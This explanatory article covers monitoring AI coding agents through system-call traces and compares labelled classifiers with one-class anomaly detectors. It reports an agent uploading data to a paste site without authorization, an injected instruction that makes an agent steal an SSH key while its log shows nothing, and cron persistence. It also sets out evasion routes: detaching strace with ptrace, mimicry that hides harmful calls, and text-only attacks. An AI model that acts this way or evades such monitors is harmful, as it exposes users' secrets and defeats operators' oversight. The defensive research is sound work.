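# Detecting agent misbehaviour with classifiers trained on labelled system-call traces

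## What a system-call trace shows and how a classifier learns from it

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a model that reasons, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts, tool calls and state. When a user asks for a bug fix, the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until the model requests no further action. It typically runs with the user's own privileges, so it can access the user's keys and passwords as well as the code.

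Attackers are only one reason a session (one run of an agent on one task) can go wrong. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a series that OpenAI began to disclose in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded them to a public paste site without authorization, because its browser tool needed a web address to cite.

One way to catch such sessions is to record the requests that the agent's programs make to the operating system, label past records as satisfactory or non-satisfactory, and use them to train a classifier, a statistical model that sorts new records. Behaviour is satisfactory if the operator accepts it, and non-satisfactory behaviour includes malice, carelessness and acts outside the task. The idea comes from intrusion detection, where researchers have used such records since 1996.

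### From one tool call to many system calls

A tool call is an action that the model requests through the agent's software, such as "run this command" or "read this file". *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, found that command execution was the most common tool call for both Claude and Codex, followed by file operations. Three tools made up over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of Codex's, so an observer learns little from the tool's name. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) points out that a shell call that runs `grep` only inspects files, while one that runs `python3` or `make` may execute tests, scripts or other code in the project.

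The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, processes and the network. To open a file, a program must call `openat` with a path, and the kernel returns either a number that identifies the open file or an error. Programmers rarely write such calls by hand because library functions make them.

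The tool call "run the tests" is one entry in the agent's own log but produces many system calls. The agent's software calls `clone` to create a new process and `execve` to load a shell into it. The shell reads the command and makes the same two calls to start Python. Python then opens and reads its configuration, its libraries and the test files, which can take hundreds of `openat` and `read` calls before any test begins. A test may start a compiler or connect to a local database. The processes output results with `write`, each process ends with `exit_group`, and the agent's software returns the printed output to the model.

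The number of system calls depends heavily on the software around the model. Hong (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran ten agent frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks and counted program launches (`execve`) per tool call. The median was 117.2 in MetaGPT, 51.6 in SWE-agent and 3.0 in CAMEL. The security company Sysdig reports about seven processes per logged action, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, but that figure comes from a product launch and has no stated method.

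An agent's log can leave out actions, including harmful ones, that the system calls record. In one of Bühler and colleagues' runs, the agent looked up seven paper titles with a short inline script, which appeared as a single action in the agent's log and as 35 connections to a bibliographic server in the system calls. In an attack that they constructed, a tampered instruction told the agent to run a script named `sync_cache.sh`. The agent's log shows one command that finished without error, while the system calls show `curl` opening the user's private SSH key and then connecting to an outside host. Monitors that work on tool calls have the same limitation. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Falco security monitor, acknowledges this about Prempti, a tool-call monitor that the Falco team introduced in May 2026. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti registers the launch of `./main`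 but nothing that `./main` does afterwards.

### Recording a trace and tying it to a session

The simplest recorder on Linux is strace. It runs a command until the command exits and prints the name, arguments and return value of each system call, as Debian's *strace(1)* describes. With the option `-f`, it also follows every process that the command starts. strace halts the process at each call, which slows it down. Several newer agent monitors instead use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel first checks these programs for safety. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% over three development tasks with Claude Code. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a slowdown of at most 8% with a tool that tracks more. These tests were small, with three to five runs of tasks that last a few minutes at most, but low figures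 are plausible because Hong found that agents spend roughly 47% to 78% of a run waiting for the model.

Practical recorders keep only part of the system-call stream. For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ACE, a corpus of labelled agent sessions, and logged 15 kinds of system call, including `execve`, `clone`, `openat`, `read`, `write`, `connect` and `sendto`. Bühler and colleagues left out frequent calls whose log entries name no file, host or program. Most of these calls act on a file that is already open. Leaving calls out keeps the logs manageable, but models trained on those logs cannot learn from the missing calls.

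All of this assumes, as *Agent-Warden* (2026) states, that the kernel and eBPF are sound, though the agent's software may not be, and that no attacker has yet gained kernel privileges. An strace that runs inside the agent's own container is more exposed to tampering. King and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could detach strace using `ptrace`, the call that strace itself depends on. The log would show the attempt, but their classifiers currently ignore it.

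A recorder on a busy machine also picks up calls from everything else running there, so each call has to be matched to the session that made it. King and colleagues start every session in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own set of processes, and attach one strace to the first process inside, so the log contains only calls from that process and its descendants. To check this, they ran 30 sessions, three at a time, and had each write its own tag into commands and file names. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried a neighbouring session's tag. The method does not cover agents that live inside a code editor, agents that run on a shared machine without a wrapper, or long-running agents that started before the recorder did.

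Zheng and colleagues isolate an agent's events without requiring a container. They build a tree from the calls that create processes and launch programs, and keep only events from the agent's descendants. This misses work that the agent leaves for a process outside the tree to do later. Bao and colleagues demonstrate the problem with cron, the Linux scheduler. The agent writes a script and a cron entry, then exits. An hour later cron, which is not a descendant of the agent, launches the script, which connects to an attacker. To catch this, they label the files and sockets that the agent touches, and a process that later opens a labelled file inherits the label. In both of their case studies, the label led back to the exchange with the model that started the misbehaviour. They have not measured how often labels fail to spread, or how often they spread too far, which would add innocent calls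 to a session's trace.

### What the trace contains and what it leaves out

Each line of a trace records the time, the system call, its arguments and the value the kernel returned. King and colleagues print four lines from a session in which credentials leak. `openat` opens `/home/user/.aws/credentials`, a file of cloud access keys, and returns the number 3. `read` reads 412 bytes from file 3. `connect` reaches an outside address, and `sendto` sends 512 bytes there. An investigator can use lines like these to work out which programs ran, which files they opened and which machines they contacted, without relying on the agent's own account of what it did. Sessions in ACE contain about 3,500 events on average.

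A system-call trace doesn't show why an agent acted, because the user's request and the model's reply normally travel over an encrypted connection and appear in the trace as unreadable bytes. Zheng and colleagues call this the semantic gap. Paths and addresses often reveal a theft, so their claim that an agent writing a data-analysis script is indistinguishable from a hijacked agent writing a malicious payload is somewhat overstated, but it holds for many acts. For example, Bao and colleagues observe that whether an edit to cron's schedule is benign or malicious depends on the request behind it.

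A classifier that works on call names and counts also makes no use of the text a program reads or writes, although strace can copy the beginning of it (up to 256 bytes per string in King and colleagues' set-up). Some attacks consist entirely of text, such as doctored tool results and messages hidden in whitespace. King and colleagues list both among the attacks that leave no signature in either their system-call records or their transcripts.

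### Two toy sessions

Two invented sessions of five calls each make the method concrete. In the satisfactory one, an agent opens a settings file, reads it in two steps, writes a change and closes it:

`openat, read, read, write, close`

In the non-satisfactory one, an agent opens a file of credentials, reads it, connects to an outside server, sends the contents and closes the file:

`openat, read, connect, sendto, close`

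A classifier needs numbers, and these numbers are its features. The easiest are counts.

| Call | Satisfactory | Non-satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| `openat` | 1 | 1 |
| `read` | 2 | 1 |
| `write` | 1 | 0 |
| `connect` | 0 | 1 |
| `sendto` | 0 | 1 |
| `close` | 1 | 1 |

Counts discard order, so a session that sent a request to a server before opening and reading a file could have the same counts as those in the right-hand column. N-grams, which are runs of n consecutive calls, keep some of the order. The satisfactory session contains the 2-grams openat–read, read–read, read–write and write–close. The non-satisfactory one contains openat–read, read–connect, connect–sendto and sendto–close. They share only openat–read, and read–connect captures the suspicious step, a file read followed immediately by a connection.

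The upload to the paste site and an upload that the user had asked for would both leave much the same five calls as the theft of credentials. Call names alone are not enough to assign the label, which depends on what the operator knows about the task. Real sessions also overlap far more than the two examples. In ACE, the median benign session and the median malicious session both had 7 `execve` and 30 `clone` calls, and the two classes differed mainly in the most extreme tenth of sessions.

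### Training, step by step

Training starts from sessions that carry labels, 0 for satisfactory and 1 for non-satisfactory, and turns each into a list of features. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives every feature a weight *w*, multiplies it by the feature's value *x*, and adds up the results together with a constant *b*:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

It then squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

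*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Fitting means finding weights that bring the scores close to the labels. With the counts above and all weights at zero, both toy sessions score 0.5, an error of +0.5 for the satisfactory session and −0.5 for the other. For each call, the procedure multiplies each session's error by the call's count, adds the products, and moves the call's weight in the opposite direction. For `connect` the sum is 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so with a step size of 1 its weight rises to +0.5, as does the weight of `sendto`. For `read` the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5, so its weight falls to −0.5, as does the weight of `write`. The weights of `openat` and `close` stay at zero because each call occurs equally often in both sessions, and the constant also stays at zero. After this step the satisfactory session scores 0.18 and the non-satisfactory one 0.62.

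The model flags sessions that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the theft and passes the settings change. But it has also learned to treat file reads as a sign of good behaviour, because of a coincidence in its two training examples. An agent that stole the credentials by reading them in ten pieces and then sending them out would score 0.02 and pass. Training on many more sessions, and more varied ones, corrects this kind of error. Real systems also use richer features and models. King and colleagues derive 57 numbers from each trace, such as counts, rates and the number of distinct addresses, and feed them to ensembles of small decision trees, among other models.

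The last step is to test the classifier on sessions that were not used to fit it or choose its threshold. Each session has to be kept whole, either in the test set or out of it. If half of a trace is used for training and the other half for testing, the classifier can score well by memorising details of that session.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the test set has 1,000 sessions, 100 of them non-satisfactory.

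| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-satisfactory | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Satisfactory | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of non-satisfactory sessions that the detector flags, here 80 / 100 = 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of satisfactory sessions that it flags, 45 / 900 = 5%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are non-satisfactory, 80 / 125 = 64%. Precision drops when misbehaviour becomes rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

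All three change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that a random non-satisfactory session scores above a random satisfactory one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two non-satisfactory sessions score 0.9 and 0.6, and three satisfactory ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

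In King and colleagues' results, whether detectors did better with system calls or with text depended on the attack. For attacks that quietly copy credentials into a log, the same detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.976 with system calls and 0.586 with prompts, tool descriptions and transcripts. For attacks that plant references in documents the agent retrieves, they averaged 0.703 with system calls and 0.906 with the text.

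Researchers therefore disagree about what a detector should learn from. Some train on sessions with both labels, as above, because they consider known misbehaviour the best guide to further misbehaviour. Others model only satisfactory behaviour and flag any departure from it, because they believe no collection of bad examples will ever be complete. Others want to judge a session's content and purpose, so they give a language model the session record and the request that led to it.

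## The case for training on labelled good and bad behaviour

Intrusion detection had two established methods before researchers trained classifiers on system calls. Misuse detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks, as antivirus software does, while anomaly detection flags departures from normal behaviour. Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues (2018) conclude in *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* that misuse detection raises few false alarms but misses many attacks, and that anomaly detection raises more but can catch new attacks. A supervised classifier also relies on known attacks, but it is less rigid than a list of attack descriptions because it generalises from examples of both attacks and harmless activity.

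The main argument for supervised training is that examples of bad behaviour teach a model which differences from past sessions tend to accompany harm, so the other differences need not raise an alarm. An agent with a new task may install packages, start a compiler and contact servers that no earlier session used, and most of this is acceptable.

### What examples of bad behaviour add

Suppose that a file read followed directly by a connection, the step that revealed the toy theft, occurs in 40% of non-satisfactory sessions and 2% of satisfactory ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.40 / 0.02 = 20. By Bayes' rule, seeing the pattern multiplies the odds that a session is non-satisfactory by this ratio. If one session in ten is non-satisfactory, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. The absence of the pattern is weaker evidence that a session is satisfactory. Its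 ratio is 0.60 / 0.98 = 0.61, which lowers the probability that the session is non-satisfactory from 10% to about 6%.

A one-class model uses only the 2% figure. It can score a pattern by its rarity among satisfactory sessions, for example with the negative logarithm of its share, but it cannot measure whether the pattern is more common in bad sessions. Three invented patterns illustrate the difference.

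| Pattern | Share of satisfactory sessions | Share of non-satisfactory sessions | Likelihood ratio | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File read, then connection | 2% | 40% | 20 | 3.9 |
| Start of an unfamiliar compiler | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 6.9 |
| Search through the home directory | 30% | 90% | 3 | 1.2 |

The one-class model gives the compiler the highest anomaly score of the three, although it is no more common in bad sessions than in good ones. The search through the home directory barely raises the score, even though it triples the odds of misbehaviour. A classifier trained on both good and bad sessions gives the compiler no weight and counts the search as moderate evidence of misbehaviour.

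Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any given false-positive rate, no test has higher recall than one that flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. Here, the ratio is the probability of a trace under misbehaviour divided by its probability under normal behaviour. Flagging the rarest sessions is equivalent only if misbehaviour is spread evenly over all possible traces, because the numerator is then the same for every session. Real misbehaviour is more concentrated. For example, a program that steals a password has to obtain it and send it somewhere, and many thefts will share those steps.

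The proof assumes that the two shares are known, but a classifier has to estimate them. If the 40% comes from four sessions out of ten, another ten could easily have given 20% or 60%. The guarantee also covers only the mixture of misbehaviour that produced the 40%, not a new kind that leaves a different pattern.

Real sessions contain many patterns, and multiplying all their ratios together is safe only if the patterns occur independently within each class, which they often don't. One upload produces both read–connect and connect–sendto, so multiplying the two ratios would count the same upload twice. Logistic regression handles this better because fitting adjusts all the weights together, dividing the weight between overlapping patterns. The sum *z* in its formula is the logarithm of the odds. If read–connect were the only feature, its fitted weight would be ln 20 − ln 0.61, or about 3.5.

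### The sendmail experiments

The approach goes back to experiments on sendmail, a Unix program that delivers email. It ran with root privileges, which gave it full control of the machine, so a flaw in it was valuable to attackers. In *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection*, Lee, Stolfo and Chan (1997) tested whether a learning program could distinguish attacks on sendmail from ordinary runs. Lee and Stolfo (1998) published the results again, with further discussion, in *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection*.

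The data came from Stephanie Forrest, whose group had recorded them for a detector that stored only normal behaviour. The normal traces covered sendmail's handling of incoming and outgoing mail. The other 11 traces came from six attacks: three traces of sscp, two each of syslog-remote, syslog-local and decode, and one each of sm5x and sm565a. Each trace listed only process numbers and call numbers, such as 5 for `open`, with no file names or addresses.

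Lee and colleagues cut the traces into overlapping windows of 7 or 11 consecutive calls, such as the seven-call window 4 2 66 66 4 138 66. They labelled every window from the normal traces "normal". They labelled a window from an attack trace "abnormal" only if it matched no window in the normal traces, because an attack run also includes plenty of ordinary activity.

They trained on the normal windows from 80% of the normal traces and the abnormal windows from four attack traces: two of sscp, one of syslog-local and one of syslog-remote. They left decode, sm5x and sm565a out of training. They repeated each experiment ten times with a different 80% of the normal traces and averaged the results.

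The learning program, RIPPER, writes if-then rules for whichever class is rarer in the training data and assigns every other window to the commoner class. One of its rules was:

`normal :- p2=104, p7=112`

Under one RIPPER rule, a window is normal if its second call is number 104 (`vtimes`) and its seventh is number 112 (`vtrace`). The researchers varied the mixture of windows so that RIPPER produced rules for normal windows in two experiments and for abnormal windows in the other two. Each rule set had 200 to 280 rules, most with two or three conditions, whereas Forrest's method checked windows against a list of about 1,500.

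Even good rules will misjudge a few windows, so to judge a whole trace the researchers grouped the window verdicts into overlapping regions of nine and counted a region as abnormal if at least five of its windows were. They suggested calling a trace an intrusion if more than about 2% of its regions were abnormal. The idea is that errors are scattered while attacks produce runs of abnormal windows. If the rules misjudged 5% of normal windows at random, only about 3 regions in 100,000 would reach five errors. In practice errors cluster, because neighbouring windows share most of their calls and one unfamiliar call can cause errors in up to 11 windows in a row. The 2% threshold leaves some room for such clusters.

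With windows of 11 calls, the percentages of abnormal regions in traces that RIPPER had not trained on were as follows.

| Trace | Other traces of this attack in training? | Rules for normal windows | Rules for abnormal windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| sscp-3 | Yes | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| syslog-remote-2 | Yes | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| syslog-local-2 | Yes | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| decode-1 | No | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| decode-2 | No | 4.4 | 2.5 |
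| sm565a | No | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| sm5x | No | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| Normal sendmail | – | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The rules for normal windows and the rules for abnormal windows both easily recognised new traces of attacks seen in training. On attacks absent from training, the rules for normal windows did much better. At the 2% threshold, they caught every attack and flagged none of the normal traces, while the rules for abnormal windows missed sm565a. With a 0.5% threshold, the rules for abnormal windows would have caught sm565a too, but nobody could have known to choose that threshold without seeing the attack first.

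Lee and Stolfo concluded that rules for normal patterns suit the detection of unknown attacks, and that rules for abnormal patterns suit known ones. Both sets of rules came from training on both labels, so the difference is in how they treat a window that no rule covers. Such a window counts as abnormal if the rules describe normal windows, and as normal if they describe abnormal ones. Many later classifiers have no explicit default for these windows. In the logistic regression described earlier, a call that never occurred in training keeps a weight of zero, so it does not affect the score.

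The experiments show that labels can work, but not that they are necessary. In a second set of experiments, Lee and colleagues trained RIPPER on only normal traces to predict one call in each window from the others. Wrong predictions raised a trace's score, especially when the broken rule had been reliable in training. When RIPPER predicted the middle call of seven, normal traces averaged 0.6, well below the lowest-scoring attack at 3.9. But the result depended on which call RIPPER predicted. When it predicted the last call of seven, normal traces scored 12.6, higher than both decode traces.

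The researchers' method of labelling windows also discarded much of the information that the likelihood ratio uses. If read–connect occurs in even one normal trace, every occurrence in an attack is labelled normal too, so the classifier cannot learn that it is 20 times as common in attacks. A classifier that labels whole sessions, as King and colleagues' does, can use that difference. The sendmail test was therefore a restricted trial of supervised learning, and it covered only one program and four traces of unfamiliar attacks.

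### Resemblance and novelty

Sommer and Paxson made the best-known general argument for training on known attacks in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a critique of how researchers had been using machine learning in security. They asked why anomaly detectors were so rare in real networks when machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation and character recognition. They answered that machine learning is good at finding things similar to what it has already seen, whereas anomaly detection requires it to find things unlike anything it has seen.

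Amazon's recommendations are one of their examples. The system looks for products that customers tend to buy together, and it has plenty of past purchases to learn from. An anomaly detector would instead look for products that customers do not normally buy together. Most pairs of products have few or no buyers in common, so the shop would learn very little from finding a rare pair. Likewise, most combinations of programs, files and servers on a computer are rare, and most of the rare ones are harmless.

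Sommer and Paxson also explain why training on a second class makes the problem easier. A detector trained only on normal activity needs a nearly perfect model of it, because any gap in the model causes false alarms. A classifier trained on examples of both classes only has to separate them, which it can do with a crude model of each. Similarly, it is easier to tell English from French than to describe English so completely that everything outside the description is an error.

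They argued that machine learning is probably better suited to finding variations of known attacks than entirely new ones, and that training on examples of those attacks alongside normal traffic makes its decisions more reliable. Their argument concerns network traffic, and the paper contains no experiment comparing the two kinds of training. It also lists the lack of training data among the main obstacles in the field. This shortage affects supervised detectors most, because somebody has to supply and label the attacks they train on.

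The argument applies to agents to the extent that their future misbehaviour resembles their past misbehaviour. When an agent reads private keys or uploads files without permission, new cases seem likely to resemble old ones, because the useful targets and the ways of sending data out are limited. Carelessness is harder to predict, since an agent can damage a project with almost any command.

### A comparison on browser agents

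Direct comparisons between supervised and one-class models on agent behaviour are scarce. Akamai, which sells protection against bots, published one in 2026. The study compared the models on telling AI agents from people by their mouse movements on a web page. Agents tend to go straight to a target and click, often pausing two to three seconds between actions, while people wander and backtrack.

Akamai's researchers collected 2,190 labelled agent sequences by running three browser agents, Comet, Atlas and Claude's Chrome extension, with standardised prompts on customers' live websites. They also collected about 85 human sessions from the same sites for each agent session. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, converted each sequence of mouse events into 64 numbers. A much smaller network then learned from the labels to classify those numbers as human or agent.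 To stop the human sessions from dominating the training, the researchers gave more weight to errors on agent sessions and added copies of those sessions with changes such as random noise or different timing.

Akamai compared this supervised network with three common methods for finding outliers: a one-class support vector machine, an isolation forest and a variational autoencoder. The supervised network did far better than all three. Akamai considered the result notable because researchers usually expect one-class methods to cope better with data unlike the training set.

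The result supports the use of labels, but it is only indirectly relevant to misbehaviour. It comes from a vendor's study of web sessions, which used mouse events instead of system calls. The network learned to recognise agents regardless of how they behaved. Three products running standardised prompts also form a fairly uniform class, which favours a method that learns the features of a class. Non-satisfactory sessions range from credential theft to a delete command with the wrong target, so a few thousand examples would cover them much less well.

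According to Akamai, the people whom the supervised network mistook for agents had usually opened a page, clicked one link and left, which is not unusual behaviour. A classifier trained on both labels can ignore harmless behaviour that is merely rare, but it will still flag harmless behaviour that resembles the target class. On an agent's machine, an upload that the user asked for would be a likely false positive.

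### Hand-written rules in a scan of shared models

Developers can also build knowledge of bad behaviour into a detector without training it. Ali and Case (2026) built ModelShield (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*), which looks for malicious code in machine-learning models shared online. Some model files can run code as soon as a user loads them, so ModelShield loads each model, feeds it an input and records the system calls. It scanned 145,000 models from three sites, including 105,000 from Hugging Face, the most widely used. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One opened a remote shell for an attacker and had 108 downloads by the time ModelShield detected it.

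ModelShield matches system calls against 195 patterns that Ali and Case derived from reported malicious models and documented attack techniques, so it is a modern form of misuse detection rather than a classifier trained on labelled traces. A pattern for credential theft requires the model to open and read a credential file, connect to an outside address, and send roughly as much data over that connection as it read from the file. Opening the file is not enough to raise an alarm, because ordinary machine-learning software sometimes accesses sensitive paths too.

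On a separate test set of 252 benign and 84 malicious files, ModelShield raised no false alarms and caught 47 of the malicious files. Most of the 37 it missed did nothing harmful when run, including 16 that only printed text. Ali and Case ran the same test on DynaHug, a one-class detector that learns from the system calls of benign models, and it flagged every file, including all 252 benign ones. They attribute this to its training on text-generation models, which made models for other tasks look like outliers. The test put DynaHug at a disadvantage, since its design calls for a separate detector for each type of task, and the test was run by developers of a rival detector. But the result clearly shows that harmless novelty can set off alarms, and an agent that moves between unrelated tasks would cause the same problem for a one-class detector.

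A list of calls that attackers use is not enough either. Ali and Case describe an earlier system by Casey and colleagues that looked for individual suspicious calls, such as `connect` and `execve`, while a model loaded. Of the models it flagged, 84% were harmless. Such calls are common in attacks but also in ordinary use, so their likelihood ratio is low. ModelShield dealt with this through conditions added by hand until harmless software no longer matched. A supervised classifier is meant to learn such conditions from examples, which saves the manual work but requires enough sessions of both good and bad behaviour.

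## The case for modelling normal behaviour alone

A supervised classifier needs examples of bad behaviour, and an operator may have none. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared several detectors on traces that included 71,760 from sendmail on a working mail server. The sendmail traces contained 44.5 million system calls but no attacks, because that version of sendmail had no known weakness. For most of the other programs, the data included only one type of attack. An operator who has run a coding agent for a month is likely to face the same imbalance, with many sessions that went well and very few that didn't.

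The few bad examples are also a poor sample, because they show only the misbehaviour that somebody happened to notice, and the next case may work differently. Warrender and colleagues considered a method by Helman and Bhangoo that compares how often a sequence occurs in normal traces and in intrusions, in effect a likelihood ratio. The basic problem they saw is that nobody knows how often a sequence occurs across all possible intrusions. Without that frequency, the ratio can only be guessed.

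A one-class model needs no list of what can go wrong and can raise an alarm the first time a new kind of misbehaviour occurs. It can also catch unintended faults. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) report in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* that their detector found email forwarding loops, failed print jobs and misconfigured systems. Detecting such faults is useful to an operator who counts carelessness as non-satisfactory.

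### Storing short sequences of calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues introduced the method in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), modelling it on the immune system's distinction between the body and foreign matter. They monitored programs that run with root privileges, because these can do the most damage and have a narrow range of behaviour. They used only the order of the system calls and ignored file names, addresses and timing.

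To collect normal behaviour, the researchers sent 112 test messages through sendmail, varying the length, content, sender and route, and including messages that bounced or that sendmail forwarded. This produced over 1.5 million system calls. They slid a window along each trace, one call at a time, and recorded in a database which calls followed which at each distance within the window. They tried windows of 5, 6 and 11 calls. With windows of 6, the database held about 1,500 entries, such as "`read` may come directly after `open`". To check a new trace, they slid the same window along it and counted the pairs that were not in the database.

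*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes a detector that stored whole windows of 10 calls instead of pairs. The group later named this version stide, short for sequence time-delay embedding. Its databases of normal behaviour were small, with 1,318 distinct windows for sendmail, 1,017 for the file-transfer server ftpd and 198 for the printing program lpr. Sendmail used 53 different calls, which could form about 10¹⁷ windows of that length, so its normal behaviour included only a tiny fraction of the possible windows. The detector depends on this, because it could never find a mismatch if normal behaviour included every possible window.

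The toy sessions show how stide works with windows of three. The satisfactory session, `openat, read, read, write, close`, puts three windows in the database:

- `openat, read, read`
- `read, read, write`
- `read, write, close`

The detector then checks the theft of credentials and a new harmless edit, `openat, read, write, close`.

| New session | Window | In the database? | Calls that differ from the closest stored window |
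|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | `openat, read, connect` | No | 1 |
| Theft | `read, connect, sendto` | No | 2 |
| Theft | `connect, sendto, close` | No | 2 |
| Harmless edit | `openat, read, write` | No | 1 |
| Harmless edit | `read, write, close` | Yes | 0 |

The theft gives three mismatches in three windows, and the harmless edit gives one in two. The edit differs from the training session only because the program read the file in one step instead of two, as it might with a shorter file. If one mismatch were enough for an alarm, the edit would cause a false positive. Most of stide's false alarms likewise come from acceptable behaviour that the training traces didn't include.

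Hofmeyr and colleagues dealt with this by counting the positions at which each new window differs from the closest stored one. In the toy example, an alarm set at two differences would flag the theft but not the edit. Warrender and colleagues instead counted the mismatches among the last 20 windows, because the attacks they had studied produced mismatches in bursts. With windows of six calls and an alarm threshold of six mismatches, they detected every intrusion in their tests except two of the nine traces from tampered login programs. But a single call that never occurred in training falls inside six consecutive windows, so one harmless new call can trigger the alarm.

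*Sequence Covering for Efficient Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (Marteau, 2017) replaces the fixed window with pieces of any length. It rebuilds a new trace from the fewest possible pieces of normal traces, and any single call can also serve as a piece. The similarity is (length − pieces + 1) / length. The harmless edit needs two pieces, `openat, read` and `write, close`, and scores 0.75. The theft needs four pieces and scores 0.4.

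### Attacks and false alarms

Hofmeyr and colleagues tested stide on attacks against sendmail, lpr and ftpd. They also compared traces of other programs with the sendmail database to see whether stide could distinguish them from sendmail. The signal in the last column is the largest distance in the trace, divided by the window length of 10.

| Trace | Mismatched windows | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| syslogd attack on sendmail | 17–30% | 0.7 |
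| sunsendmailcp attack on sendmail | 25% | 0.6 |
| decode attack on sendmail | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| lprcp attack on lpr | 9% | 0.5 |
| Attack on ftpd | 38% | 0.7 |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 22% and 33% | 0.6 |
| Forwarding loop in sendmail | 10–18% | 0.4–0.6 |
| Ordinary run of `ls`, which lists files | 75% | 0.6 |
| Ordinary run of `ftp`, which transfers files | 90% | 0.7 |

The detector found every attack without training on any of them. The decode attack was the hardest to detect. It makes sendmail overwrite a file through a feature that older installations had, so most of its calls are ordinary.

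These tests could not produce false positives, because the researchers had built the database to cover all the normal behaviour in them. To measure false alarms, they recorded people's print jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where 77 machines produced 2,766 jobs in two weeks. They trained on 700 jobs and set the threshold just low enough to catch their one attack on lpr. About one job in 100 raised a false alarm, or about two jobs a day, and training on 1,400 jobs halved the rate. The causes included a missing device file, an unusual kind of file link and a disk too full for the log. An administrator might want to know about some of these, so Hofmeyr and colleagues did not count them all as false positives. Because they used only one attack to set the threshold, the results give little indication of the false-alarm rate at a threshold low enough to catch attacks in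 general.

The training traces also have to be free of misbehaviour, because a one-class model learns to treat whatever they contain as normal. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues warn that a detector trained on data with hidden attacks may later treat similar attacks as normal. The check was easy for lpr because the known attack needed 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, and the monitored systems never handled more than 200 a day. An operator worried about unknown misbehaviour has no such test. Training only on satisfactory sessions avoids the need to collect bad examples, but somebody still has to check that those sessions contain no misbehaviour.

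Some attacks produce no unusual sequence of calls. Hofmeyr and colleagues expected their detector to miss an intruder who uses another person's account or who seizes a file just before a program restricts access to it. Attackers can also disguise their calls. In their 2008 review, Forrest and colleagues describe an attack by Wagner and Dean that hid 8 harmful calls among 128 calls with no effect, so every window of calls looked normal. The attacker first had to insert code into a running program and know which sequences the detector had stored. An agent that writes and runs its own programs wouldn't need to break into one, but it would still need to know the stored sequences.

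### One-class support vector machines

Stide can only say whether a window is in its list and how far it is from the nearest entry. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the satisfactory examples instead. Each example, which can be a session or a single window, is a list of features such as call counts. The model then compares examples with a similarity function, often the Gaussian kernel:

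*k*(*x*, *y*) = e^(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²)

Here ‖*x* − *y*‖² is the squared distance between two examples. The similarity is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by γ. The score of a new example is a weighted sum of its similarities to the *n* training examples, minus a constant:

*f*(*x*) = α₁*k*(*x*₁, *x*) + … + αₙ*k*(*x*ₙ, *x*) − ρ

The model flags the example if the score is negative. Fitting chooses the weights α and the constant ρ so that the boundary encloses most of the training examples as tightly as it can. The examples that keep a weight above zero are the support vectors, and they lie on the boundary or outside it. The operator sets ν, which caps the share of training examples that may fall outside. With ν = 0.01, the boundary excludes at most 1% of them, which also lets the model tolerate a few bad sessions in the training data. ν predicts the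 false-positive rate on new sessions only if they come from the same mixture of tasks as the training sessions.

In the toy example, the harmless edit has one `read` fewer than the training session, so its squared distance from that session is 1. The theft differs by one in each of four counts, so its squared distance is 4. With γ = 0.5, their similarities to the training session are 0.61 and 0.14. A boundary fitted to that one session would contain only that session and exclude both the edit and the theft. With more varied training sessions, the boundary could include the edit and still exclude the theft.

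A third session, identical to the training session except for ten extra reads, would be at a squared distance of 100 from it, much further than the theft. Developers reduce this effect by rescaling the counts, for example by taking logarithms. They still have to choose the scale without labelled examples of misbehaviour to show which differences matter.

### Surprise as a score

Other one-class detectors predict the next call. A sequence model trained on satisfactory traces assigns a probability *p* to each possible next call, and the surprise of the call that occurs is −log₂ *p* bits. After `openat, read`, a model might give `write` a probability of 0.3 and `connect` a probability of 0.01. The surprise is then 1.7 bits for the edit, which calls `write` next, and 6.6 bits for the theft, which calls `connect`.

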